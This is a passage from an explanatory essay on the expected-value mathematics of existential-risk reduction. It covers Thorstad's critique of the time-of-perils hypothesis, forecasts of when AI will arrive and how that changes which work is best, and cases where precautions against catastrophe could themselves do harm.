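As the forecast risk rises, the value of the work can therefore rise and then fall. If ten dangerous centuries are followed by a risk of 0.1% per century, halving this century's risk is worth about 8 centuries when the risk per century in the dangerous period is 2%, 20 when it is 10%, and 14 when it is 20%.

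### Better centuries and longer-lasting effects

The assumption that every century is worth the same may be too gloomy, since later centuries could hold more people with better lives. Thorstad tries several kinds of growth while keeping the risk constant. Under linear growth, the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first. Under quadratic growth it is worth a hundred times as much, and under cubic growth a thousand times. Removing a tenth of this century's risk then has the following values, measured in centuries like the present one:

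| Growth in the value of a century | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

With any of these kinds of growth, a higher risk makes the work less valuable, because humanity is less likely to reach the best centuries. But growth also raises the work's value at every level of risk. With cubic growth, which might describe a civilisation spreading through space in all directions, the work is worth 60 centuries even on a pessimist's view of the risk.

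Exponential growth could remove the limit. With a risk of 20% per century, the expected value of the future is infinite if each century is worth at least 25% more than the last, which takes growth of only about 0.2% a year. Thorstad considers endless exponential growth implausible. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would exceed 10<sup>100</sup> dollars within 110 centuries. This is a good objection to endless growth, but a long period of growth could still make the future worth far more than four centuries.

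Work done now might also reduce the risk in later centuries, for example by founding an institution that lasts. In the basic model, eliminating the risk for N centuries is worth N centuries. Permanently reducing it by a fraction f is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. Halving a 20% risk forever is therefore worth 5 centuries and halving a 0.1% risk forever is worth 1,000, so a higher risk again makes the work less valuable. These figures are larger than half a century, but it is hard to think of work that would halve the risk for thousands of years.

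Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, calculates the risk by the year instead of the century and combines four patterns of risk with five patterns of growth. With constant risk and no growth, work that removes 0.01% of the risk for five years is worth about four hours of life in a world like today's. A time of perils alone raises this to three days, and cubic growth alone to four months. With both, the work is worth about 55,000 years, roughly a hundred million times as much as with neither.

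In another scenario, a second dangerous period follows the first after a long lull, which reduces the value of the same work by only about a fifth. The argument from a time of perils therefore doesn't require permanent safety. Gradually declining risk gives almost the same value as constant risk, although Muñoz Morán warns that these results can be misleading, depending on the rate of decline and the time horizon.

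Making the effects of work last longer adds the most value when they would otherwise be short-lived. With constant risk and no growth, work whose effects last 50 years is worth nearly ten times as much as work whose effects last five, but 2,000 years of effects are worth only 1.5 times as much as 500. Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions have effects lasting more than 50 years. Political and technological change may undo them, or somebody else might have done the same thing a few years later. According to the report, there is also very little data for choosing between the scenarios, so the specific figures deserve little trust. Still, people who give the same forecast for this century could disagree enormously about the value of the work if they disagree about the scenario.

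### Is this a time of perils?

Humanity could hardly have lasted for hundreds of thousands of years at a risk of 20% per century, so anyone who puts the current risk that high must think it rose fairly recently. The usual explanation is that people have invented more dangerous technologies. But they will probably go on inventing them, which might suggest the risk will keep rising. Anyone who expects the risk to fall a lot needs some reason to think humanity will learn to control what it invents.

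Sagan hoped that wisdom would catch up with power, and Ord similarly suggests that humanity is like an adolescent who may grow more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad objects that neither explains how this would lower the risk far enough. He considers what unity might achieve. A country that looks after only its own citizens ignores most of the benefit of preventing extinction, but India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's people. A united world would therefore care about less than seven times as many people as either of them does, and only twenty times as many as a country with 5%. A fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% is two-thousandfold. The comparison is rough, because risk need not fall in proportion to concern, but it shows how large a fall the hypothesis requires.

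Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, additional consumption improves their lives less and they have more to lose by dying, so it makes sense for them to spend more on safety. In his economic model, the risk may rise for some centuries, but under certain conditions the best allocation of resources eventually drives it towards zero. A commenter on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspected that this conclusion depends mainly on assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast enough.

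Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has several objections. In Aschenbrenner's model, consumption creates the risk, whereas most pessimists worry about technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. Safety research can also create risks, since a technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth could push one towards it. Societies may also spend less on safety than they should, because each country would rather let others pay to protect everyone. Jones's conclusion that the best budget for AI risk is far larger than current spending supports this last objection.

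Sagan also thought that civilisations have to settle other planets to survive. An asteroid is very unlikely to destroy two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from a hostile AI that had taken over Earth, or from terrorists who could send a pathogen there. Mathers (2025), who wrote the forum post *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, is more hopeful about settling many star systems, and suggested in a comment that the risk could be under one in 100,000 per century with about 60 expanding colonies, partly because nothing can travel between them faster than light. That seems plausible for most dangers, but such colonies may be thousands of years away. If the risk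 stays at 20% until then, humanity will probably not live to build them.

*High Risk, Low Reward* sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing every other risk, which may be the most important possibility. Thorstad mentions it in a footnote and says it raises too many questions for one paper. The omission matters because many pessimists think AI is the largest danger of this century. If AI that goes well would also make later centuries safe, the dangerous period could be short, and work on AI risk could be worth far more than the basic model suggests. But whether AI would do that is hard to forecast.

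### One risk among several

The work considered so far reduces existential risk as a whole, but most real projects address one danger. If b is the part of this century's risk that comes from pathogens, removing a fraction f of it raises the chance of survival by f × b. With a constant total risk r, the value is f × b × v/r. For a given f and v, the value therefore depends on b/r, the share of the total risk that comes from pathogens.

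Suppose pathogens account for 3 percentage points of a total risk of 15%. Halving the risk from pathogens is then worth a tenth of a century. Someone who thinks every danger is twice as large should value the work equally, because pathogens still make up a fifth of the total. But someone who agrees about pathogens and puts the total at 30% because they are more worried about AI should value the same work half as much. A funder may therefore need to estimate the risk from AI to judge how much pandemic preparedness is worth.

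Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that leading estimates ignore this background risk. Including it can greatly raise the cost of saving a life. In the usual case for priority, a $20 billion asteroid-deflection system saves a life for every $400. If 10 billion people live in each century and the total risk is 0.1% per century, the same system saves 5 million lives at $4,000 each, about the same as bed nets. If the total risk is 20% per century, it saves 25,000 lives at $800,000 each.

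Thorstad makes the same correction to the research by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie on which Greaves and MacAskill base their pandemic figures. One of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three methods gives a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. With a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending reduces the risk only in this century, the cost rises further, to between $35,000 and $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for global health charities is about $100. With the method that gives the highest risk from pathogens, the cost is still $250 to $1,000, so better evidence about pathogens would also be useful.

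Another of the three mistakes is to confuse the risk over the whole future with the risk in one period. Bostrom calculated that if Earth could support 10<sup>16</sup> future lives over a billion years, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. That reduction is larger than it sounds, because it applies to the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk has to be below about two in a million per century. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%, and people living now have little control over most of those centuries.

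The third mistake is to assume that humanity will have as many children as it has room for. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, compared with more than 5 in 1965, and fertility in many countries is well below the level that keeps a population stable. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. In that case, halving a 20% risk of extinction would save at most about 3 billion future lives, however safe later centuries were.

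Fertility might recover, since groups that have many children could become a larger share of the population. Thorstad thinks this would take centuries, during which their descendants might come to want fewer children. Ryan Greenblatt, answering Mathers, thinks low fertility won't last unless people actively prevent it from rising. He adds that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds, and he sees no clear group that would oppose this. Trends in human births are a poor guide to how many digital minds there would be.

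If the risk of extinction is high, the work might not be worthwhile even if humanity spread through space. Christian Tarsney compared a project that raises the chance of surviving the next thousand years with a sure gain of 10,000 years of healthy life. He assumed that humanity would later settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. The project is then better only if the long-run risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. This threshold is a maximum, unlike the break-even probability in the foundation's choice, which was a minimum. Thorstad thinks each colony would probably spend a thousand years filling its own planet before sending settlers to the next, which would lower the threshold to about 0.15%.

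### A small chance of a safe future

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argued in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that these corrections are too small to matter. A funder only has to believe there is a reasonable chance that the risk will fall to almost nothing. If there is a 10% chance that such safety is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would survive long enough to reach it, the work is still worth a hundredth of what it would be if safety were assured. Some estimates of the possible future population are as high as 10<sup>52</sup>, and dividing a number that large by a hundred makes little practical difference.

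The same reasoning works with more modest numbers. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after this century and stay there. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century if the risk stays at 20% and 1,000 centuries if it falls, so its expected value is about 10.5 centuries. Nearly all of that value comes from the view the person thinks is probably wrong. On that view, the work is worth more if the present risk is higher, so the forecast of the present risk matters again.

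Thorstad concluded in a 2022 paper that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false", and in the published version he calls the arguments for it inconclusive. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell pointed out that neither conclusion is enough to dismiss the hypothesis, because a hypothesis can be probably false and still contribute most of the expected value.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique posted on a forum, makes a related point about uncertainty over a constant risk. The economist Nicholas Stern used a figure of 0.1% per year, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought at least ten times too high. Someone who finds both credible should value the future at close to what Ng's figure implies, because the long futures that a low risk allows make up most of the average. Halving this century's risk is still worth half a century on either figure, but removing a fixed number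 of percentage points becomes more valuable. If the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk by 0.05 points is worth a quarter of a century, a hundred times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to be 20%.

Thorstad answered later that month in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog. He objects to giving a claim a 1% chance without evidence for it. One could just as easily imagine a dictator who tortures everyone for a very long time, and the fact that this is possible doesn't tell us how likely it is. The time of perils hypothesis also requires the risk to be high now, fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or 100,000, and stay low for a million years or more. Thorstad doesn't think it's obvious that the probability of all this is anywhere near 1%, or even one in 10<sup>15</sup>.

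Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that the 1% was only an illustration, and that the time of perils is much more credible than the dictator. This seems right. People have proposed specific ways the risk might fall, and Thorstad's objections to them are good reasons for doubt, but they don't come close to showing that the chance is one in 10<sup>15</sup>. But the work needs more than just some chance of safety to be valuable. If the chance that the risk falls to 0.01% per century is one in 10,000 instead of 1%, it adds only a tenth of a century to the value of halving this century's risk. If the risk would instead fall to one in a million per century, the same chance adds ten centuries. The value of the work therefore depends on how quickly one's credence declines as the imagined future gets safer, and nobody has much evidence about that.

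Surviving this century might also do little to make lasting safety more likely. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on Mathers's question, suspects that the easiest way to prevent extinction in one year is to postpone it to the next. He knows of no detailed model of how reducing near-term risk changes the chance of lasting safety.

Thorstad replies more broadly that his opponents can rely on only a limited number of small probabilities before the work loses its advantage. They might give a 1% chance to a time of perils, another 1% to a very large population, and another to the moral theory on which they should maximise expected value. If these are independent, each divides the value of the work by a hundred. Work that is initially ten billion times better than the alternative would still be a hundred times better after four such divisions, but only equal to it after five.

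## How beliefs about timing change which work is best

People who agree about how likely a catastrophe is may still disagree about when it would come. Timing matters because some work helps almost immediately, while other work takes a decade to help. Most of the writing on this problem is about AI, where informed people's forecasts range from a year or two to many decades.

Leverage is how much difference a given effort makes if a particular scenario happens. A project's value is the sum, over all scenarios, of its leverage in each one times that scenario's probability. This is the expected-value rule again, with arrival dates as the states. Suppose a funder is choosing among three projects and thinks the danger could arrive early, in the middle or late. Project A might test today's AI systems, B might train new researchers, and C might improve general emergency planning.

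| | Early | Middle | Late | Expected value at 20/40/40 | At 40/40/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 1 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

With credences of 20% in early arrival, 40% in the middle date and 40% in late arrival, A is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.6, and B is the best choice at 4.2. If the funder swaps the credences for early and late arrival, A becomes the best choice at 5.4, although the funder's view of what each project would achieve has not changed. If the credence in the middle date stays at 40%, A becomes better than B when the chance of early arrival reaches about 24%.

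A less likely scenario can matter more than the most likely one. Under the first set of credences, early arrival has a 20% chance but accounts for more than half of A's expected value.

C does some good whenever the danger comes, much like the policies on Clark's list. It meets the worth-doing version of the no-regret claim if it is cheap enough, but it isn't the best option on either forecast, or on any other. If half the money does half the good, a funder who splits the budget evenly between A and B gets 5.5, 3.5 and 3.5 in the three scenarios, which is more than C yields in any of them. C would have to yield more than 5.4 in every scenario to be the best single project for both forecasters, who could then ignore their disagreement about timing, at least for this choice.

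### Three dates for automated AI research

Mia Taylor and William MacAskill tried to compare leverage across three scenarios in Forethought's January 2026 research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*. In these scenarios, AI systems take over all the research needed to improve AI by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The comparison sets aside how likely each date is.

Some work clearly suits one date better than another. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most useful if the date is 2027. Outreach to school pupils, support for politicians in junior offices, and building up AI safety research in China take years to have an effect, so they are more useful if the date is 2035 or 2045.

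Taylor and MacAskill think the earliest date doesn't necessarily offer the most leverage. People sometimes argue that it must, because few others would have had time to help and the risk of AI taking control from humans would be higher. But a later date would give people worried about AI more time to gather money, train researchers and understand the problem. The effective altruism community, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. However, governments and other funders would probably be spending more by then too, which would leave fewer good opportunities.

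The value of preventing a takeover also depends on what happens afterwards. For this kind of work,

value = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the second term by multiplying four probabilities: that no small group seizes nearly all power, that no other catastrophe ruins the future, that people with good enough values have influence, and that those people don't go wrong when they reflect on their values or bargain with others. A score of 1 would mean humanity was certain to avoid all four failures.

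| Value of the future without a takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both rank 2035 first. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which doesn't change the order.) In 2027 a sudden leap in AI abilities would make it easier for a few people to seize power, and by 2045 authoritarian governments, especially China's, would be more likely to have a large share of control. The future after 2035 is worth 1.29 times the future after 2027 on Taylor's figures and 1.54 times on MacAskill's. So someone who could lower takeover risk by one percentage point if the date were 2035 would have more leverage in 2027 only if they could lower the risk then by more than about 1.3 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's.

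Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet that condition. They think funders should focus on AI arriving closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should perhaps focus on AI arriving around 2045. Their work is worth little if humanity doesn't avoid a takeover, and humanity is more likely to avoid one if AI arrives late.

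The estimates deserve little weight. Taylor and MacAskill call many of the inputs "illegible guesses", and their scores for the same date differ by a factor of three to five. They say they could easily have ranked 2027 first with a slightly different model or on a different day. They originally expected the later dates to come out best, and changed their minds partly because they had underestimated how much China's role would matter.

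The formula is more useful than the numbers because it shows why a researcher and a funder with identical forecasts might be right to prepare for different dates. The forecast still matters, since a date with 1.5 times the leverage of another deserves less attention if it is half as likely.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

Toby Ord, whose risk estimates Shulman and Thornley used, argues in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) that nobody should plan around a single date. He is forecasting the arrival of AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away.

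Ord's main reason is that well-informed people disagree, and it would be arrogant to give almost no chance to the others being right. Individual forecasters also tend to be less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting powerful AI soon. The most likely year in his forecast was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all mental work by then, and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050. Ord divides the same forecast by American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for all later terms. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would therefore probably be preparing for the wrong one.

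Ord warns officials not to respond to this uncertainty by choosing whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns them not to wait for experts to agree, which may not happen until it is too late to prepare.

Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge by giving early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify, because that is when they would be least prepared. Likewise, in the funder's example, A is still slightly better than B if the chance of early arrival is 25% and the chance of late arrival is 35%. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and be betting on early arrival. He isn't sure, because it is hard to find out what all of them are doing.

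If they are, they may be neglecting work that takes five years or more to pay off, such as founding a research field, training students, writing a book or rising through a government department. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members, and Ord reckons that it had done thousands of times as much good as he would have done alone. Anyone who counted only its first three years would have thought it a poor use of time.

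Ord used to think he had no time to write another book. A book needs about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years at one in five. If a late book is worthless, that chance reduces the book's expected value to 80% of what it would otherwise be. Writing the book is then better than a quicker project if a book that comes out in time would do more than 1.25 times as much good.

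That calculation holds the value of the quicker project fixed. Ord acknowledges that work on AI safety and governance may be worth more now, while few people do it, and that this can matter more than the chance that a slower project pays off too late. Overall, he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time once they consider when AI might arrive.

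A commenter on the essay accepted that forecasts should be broad but thought that most people should still focus on early arrival. The commenter gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. If that were the deadline for the book, its expected value would be halved, so it would have to do twice as much good as the quicker project to be equally worthwhile. Both forecasters should therefore choose the book if it would do three times as much good. If it would do 1.5 times as much, the commenter should choose the quicker project and the other forecaster should choose the book.

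The commenter also argued that work aimed at early arrival is still useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. This is plausible for research on current AI systems, since the researchers gain skills they can use later, whereas a student still in training when AI arrives can't do much. If it is true of A, then A's yield of 1 in the late scenario is too low. At the original 20/40/40 credences, A would overtake B if that yield were more than 2.5.

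Taylor and MacAskill argue that some of the work for later dates achieves less if it is delayed, which is a reason not to work only on early arrival until people know they have time. For example, if a research field grows by 20% a year, founding it five years sooner makes it about 2.5 times as large at any later date.

### Acting as if one's work counts

In card games, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. If only a heart can win, the player should play as if the next card will be a heart, however unlikely that is. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish recommends this attitude to people who think humanity will probably not survive advanced AI. They should admit that success is unlikely, look for solutions that might work, and concentrate on improving the odds.

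The reasoning behind this is sound. Suppose a researcher can work on one of two projects. The first would avert a catastrophe in a set of scenarios with a total probability of 2%, and the second in a different set with a total probability of 6%. In the other 92%, either no catastrophe is coming or neither project can stop it. Those scenarios don't affect the comparison, just as they didn't when the foundation was choosing between two stockpiles. The second project is three times as good, and it would still be three times as good if the figures were 0.2% and 0.6%. The researcher can therefore choose it without deciding how likely humanity is to survive.

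The same reasoning wouldn't settle a choice between the second project and bed nets, because bed nets save people in many of the scenarios where the project achieves nothing. So acting as if one's work counts can help someone choose between ways of preventing a catastrophe, but it can't establish the best-option version of the no-regret claim.

The scenarios in which work makes the most difference can also differ from those in which humanity is most likely to survive. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and the chance of survival is 10% if it arrives early and 90% if it arrives late. If the same effort would raise that chance to 15% in the early case and 91% in the late one, it does five times as much good in the early case. Confusing the two kinds of scenario would favor planning for late arrival, because if humanity survives, there is a 90% chance that AI came late.

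Work often makes the most difference when the outcome is close, just as a vote matters most in a close election. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks humanity will almost certainly not survive AI, measures progress by the logarithm of the odds of survival. Suppose some work multiplies those odds by 1.1. This adds about 2.4 percentage points to the chance of survival if that chance starts at 50%, but only about 0.1 points if it starts at 1% or 99%.

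Yudkowsky warns against planning for a world in which one's favourite scheme works. In his experience, people who do this keep making convenient assumptions. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they reason that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. If each of five independent assumptions has a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about one in 3,000. Yudkowsky says that this reasoning could justify at most one such assumption, and that people who rely on it usually don't count how many they have made.

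Expected value reasoning allows a plan to rest on more than one assumption. Each assumption reduces the plan's expected value, as do the small probabilities that Thorstad's opponents rely on, but the plan could still be better than the alternatives. The mistake is forgetting to multiply the plan's value by the probabilities of its assumptions. Since people apparently do this often, a strict limit of one assumption may be a sensible precaution.

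Yudkowsky also objects that humanity's best chance may come from something nobody has thought of. There is no complete list of the ways a catastrophe might be averted. He expects that if people survive, it will be because they kept facing the facts and were ready to use unexpected luck. Someone who has committed everything to one scheme may have no money or credibility left when that luck comes.

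### One person's choice and a community's portfolio

A funder who can afford only one project has to choose between A and B, but a community can fund both and often should, because the first money spent on a project usually does more good than the last. Suppose each project in the funder's example costs $10 million, and a second $10 million would do half as much good as the first in every scenario. At credences of 20/40/40, spending $20 million on B yields 4.2 + 2.1 = 6.3, while spending $10 million each on A and B yields 3.6 + 4.2 = 7.8.

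The disagreement about timing now matters less. With credences of 40/40/20, spending all $20 million on A yields 8.1, while splitting it between A and B yields 8.6. Two communities with these forecasts should therefore fund the same two projects, even though two funders with the same forecasts but only $10 million each should make opposite choices. If either community had another $10 million, it should fund C, which would yield 3.0, more than a second grant to A or B. But a community that was confident enough about the date should still spend everything on one project. At 70/20/10, for example, spending $20 million on A yields about 11.6, and splitting it yields 9.8.

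The right choice for one person depends on what others are already doing. At 20/40/40, the next $10 million should go to A if other funders have covered B, even though B was the better project to begin with. The right choice also depends on the person's abilities. Someone who already advises a government can be useful within months, while a first-year student probably can't, so they may be right to prepare for different dates even if they agree on the probabilities. Ord therefore directs much of his advice about balance to funders, career advisers and others who can influence what a whole community does.

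### Whether timing changes people's views on policy

Governments need public support for much of this work, and advocates might hope to win it by telling people that the danger is close. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested something similar in a survey experiment on 2,440 American adults, which UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three groups that read about "transformative AI" causing job losses. The date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group.

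Shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs, or more willing to support a universal basic income, limits on automation, or funding for retraining. Menon and Zhang found that the three groups combined were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but did not differ in their policy preferences. Zhang had found much the same in three earlier experiments. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) reports that making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

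Timing may still matter to policy despite this result, because the participants may not have believed what they read. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the dates had little effect on when people expected job losses, and that only the 2060 date significantly raised their worry about losing work. The researchers suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a warning of imminent disruption. Since people's forecasts barely changed, the experiment can't show what they would want if their forecasts changed a lot.

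The experiment was also about unemployment, and people may respond differently to a threat to their lives. Menon and Zhang surveyed people in March 2024, after they had read one short text, so they could not observe how years of news about AI might affect people. Still, their results suggest that advocates shouldn't expect much new support from announcing an earlier date. They may even lose support if the date passes without incident, which is one of Ord's reasons for not summing up a forecast in a single year.

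## When work on catastrophic risk could do harm

The table that compared preventing a catastrophe with doing nothing left out the state in which the work itself causes the catastrophe. If q is still the chance that the work averts the catastrophe and h is the chance that it causes one, the expected advantage of acting is 1,000q − 1,000h − 1. With q at 2%, the advantage falls from 19 to 9 if h is 1%, and to −1 if h is 2%.

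If work on catastrophic risk could itself cause a catastrophe, even the worth-doing version of the no-regret claim may fail. Free work would no longer dominate doing nothing, because it would be worth doing only if it were more likely to avert a catastrophe than to cause one.

### Precautions that went wrong

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and urging faster research. The physicist Leo Szilard, who drafted most of it, feared that Germany would build one first. Germany never came close, but the American project that followed produced the first atomic bombs in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Physicists would probably have built a bomb sooner or later anyway, so it is hard to know how much difference the letter made. Still, a precaution against a German bomb helped create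 a technology that now threatens everyone. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail, so whether he regretted his precaution depended on a forecast about Germany.

Warnings can also alert people to ways of causing harm. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that his side had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies repeatedly expressed concern about how easy they were to make. This danger is why Clark doubted whether to publicise specific misuses of AI.

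Precautions can also reduce public trust. After a soldier in New Jersey died of swine flu in February 1976, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme in December. The vaccine had caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The epidemic never came. Critics have blamed the episode for later distrust of vaccination, though that effect is hard to measure.

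Famous failures are a poor guide to how often precautions backfire. But they do show that h isn't always small enough to ignore.

### Survival at a price

A precaution can also work as intended and still leave the world worse off. Forethought gives an example in which terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century with advanced biological weapons. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future is otherwise worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it.

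If the terrorists' chance of success were above 5%, the world government would be the better choice, so this decision too has a break-even probability.

Forethought uses this case against Maxipok, a rule from Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. The name is short for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Someone who follows the rule accepts the world government, because it raises that probability from 99% to 100%. To show what the rule misses, Forethought divides an action's effect on expected value into two parts:

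effect = (change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe) × (value of the future without the action) + (chance of avoiding catastrophe with the action) × (change in the value of the future)

In both parts, "the future" means a future without an existential catastrophe. For the world government, the first part is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × −5 = −5, so the total is −4. Maxipok counts only the first part, which gives a value of 1.

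Ignoring the second part would be reasonable if people could do little to change it. Forethought calls the condition that would justify this "Dichotomy". It holds if almost every possible future is either very good or close to worthless, and nothing we do can produce one in between. Bostrom accepted that existential risk is a less useful concept if possible futures vary continuously in value.

One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is nearly as good as possible. Forethought replies that this is far from certain, because an immortal dictator might work out what is morally best and not care, or might avoid finding out for fear of being persuaded.

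Another argument is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be. If a hundred billion very happy people already come close to that limit, most futures in which humanity survives might be about equally good. But badness doesn't seem to have a limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad. Forethought points out that if only goodness has a limit, even a chance of about one in 10<sup>22</sup> that someone devotes all the accessible stars to producing suffering could make human survival bad in expectation, which would count against following Maxipok.

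The best uses of resources might also be thousands of times better than almost any others, in which case only a future devoted to them would be worth much. Forethought is undecided about this, but notes that different groups might divide up space. The value of the future would then depend on how much space went to groups with good values, and people today might be able to influence that share.

Forethought thinks that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, since digital systems can copy themselves and check that their goals haven't changed. This would undermine one defense of a narrow focus on survival, which is that nothing else we do will still matter in millions of years. Forethought considers such permanent arrangements at least as likely to begin this century as extinction is to occur. That is a bold forecast, but anyone who rejects the world government because its harm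 would be permanent needs a forecast like it. If the authoritarian control lasted only a few centuries, it might be worth accepting for the sake of survival.

### Which world gets saved

In the world government example, the future is good whichever choice people make. If some possible futures are bad, preventing extinction can be harmful even if it has no side effects. It then matters which kind of future the work is likely to save.

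Suppose we think human nature is equally likely to be peaceful or violent. The long-term future is worth +100 if it is peaceful and −60 if it is violent, because violent people will keep returning to war and cruelty. An asteroid is equally likely to hit Earth in either case, so the future we save by stopping one is worth, on average, 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = +20.

A war that would cause extinction is different, because it is more likely if people are violent. Suppose it is nine times as likely. If someone stops such a war, there is a 90% chance that they have saved a violent world, and the future they have saved is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 60 = −44 on average.

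| | Chance that people are peaceful | Chance that people are violent | Average value of the future saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping an asteroid | 50% | 50% | +20 |
| Stopping a war | 10% | 90% | −44 |

Someone can think that the future is good on average, and that a war and an asteroid would kill the same number of people, and still have reason to prevent only the asteroid. If the war has a 1% chance of happening in the peaceful case and a 9% chance in the violent one, its overall chance is 5%. Eliminating that risk changes expected value by 0.05 × −44 = −2.2, while eliminating a 5% risk from an asteroid changes it by +1. With these values for the two futures, preventing a war is harmful in expectation if the war is more than about 1.7 times as likely in the violent case as in the peaceful one.

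The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Wars can start by accident among fairly peaceful people, which would lower the ratio, and a narrow escape might make people more careful afterwards. The method of prevention also matters. Better locks on missiles don't change human nature, but a programme that makes countries more cooperative may improve the future as well as save it. Each percentage point of probability that the programme moves from the violent future to the peaceful one is worth 1.6.

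### Not knowing whether the future is good

The example assumes that we can put numbers on the good and bad futures. Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, doubts that we know much about whether the long-term future will contain more good than bad. Human welfare has improved in many ways, but that trend would have to continue for millions of years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political and economic predictions were little better than chance even five years ahead.

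In the strong form of this ignorance, we know nothing about the balance of good and bad. Kruus argues that we should then assume that every possible utopia is just as likely as a matching dystopia, so the expected value of the long-term future is zero. Preventing extinction would still save the people alive at the time, but it would not have enormous expected value beyond that.

Kruus applies this to the same $250 billion of health spending that Greaves and MacAskill considered. In the original research, Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted extinction as a loss of 10<sup>16</sup> future years of life. If only people alive today count, at 50 years each, the loss is 400 billion years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie gave six estimates of the cost of saving a year of life, and five were below $100, which is Kruus's figure for the best global health charities. With the smaller loss, only one of the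 six is below $100. A funder who accepts strong ignorance can therefore still support the spending, but has little reason to think it is the best option.

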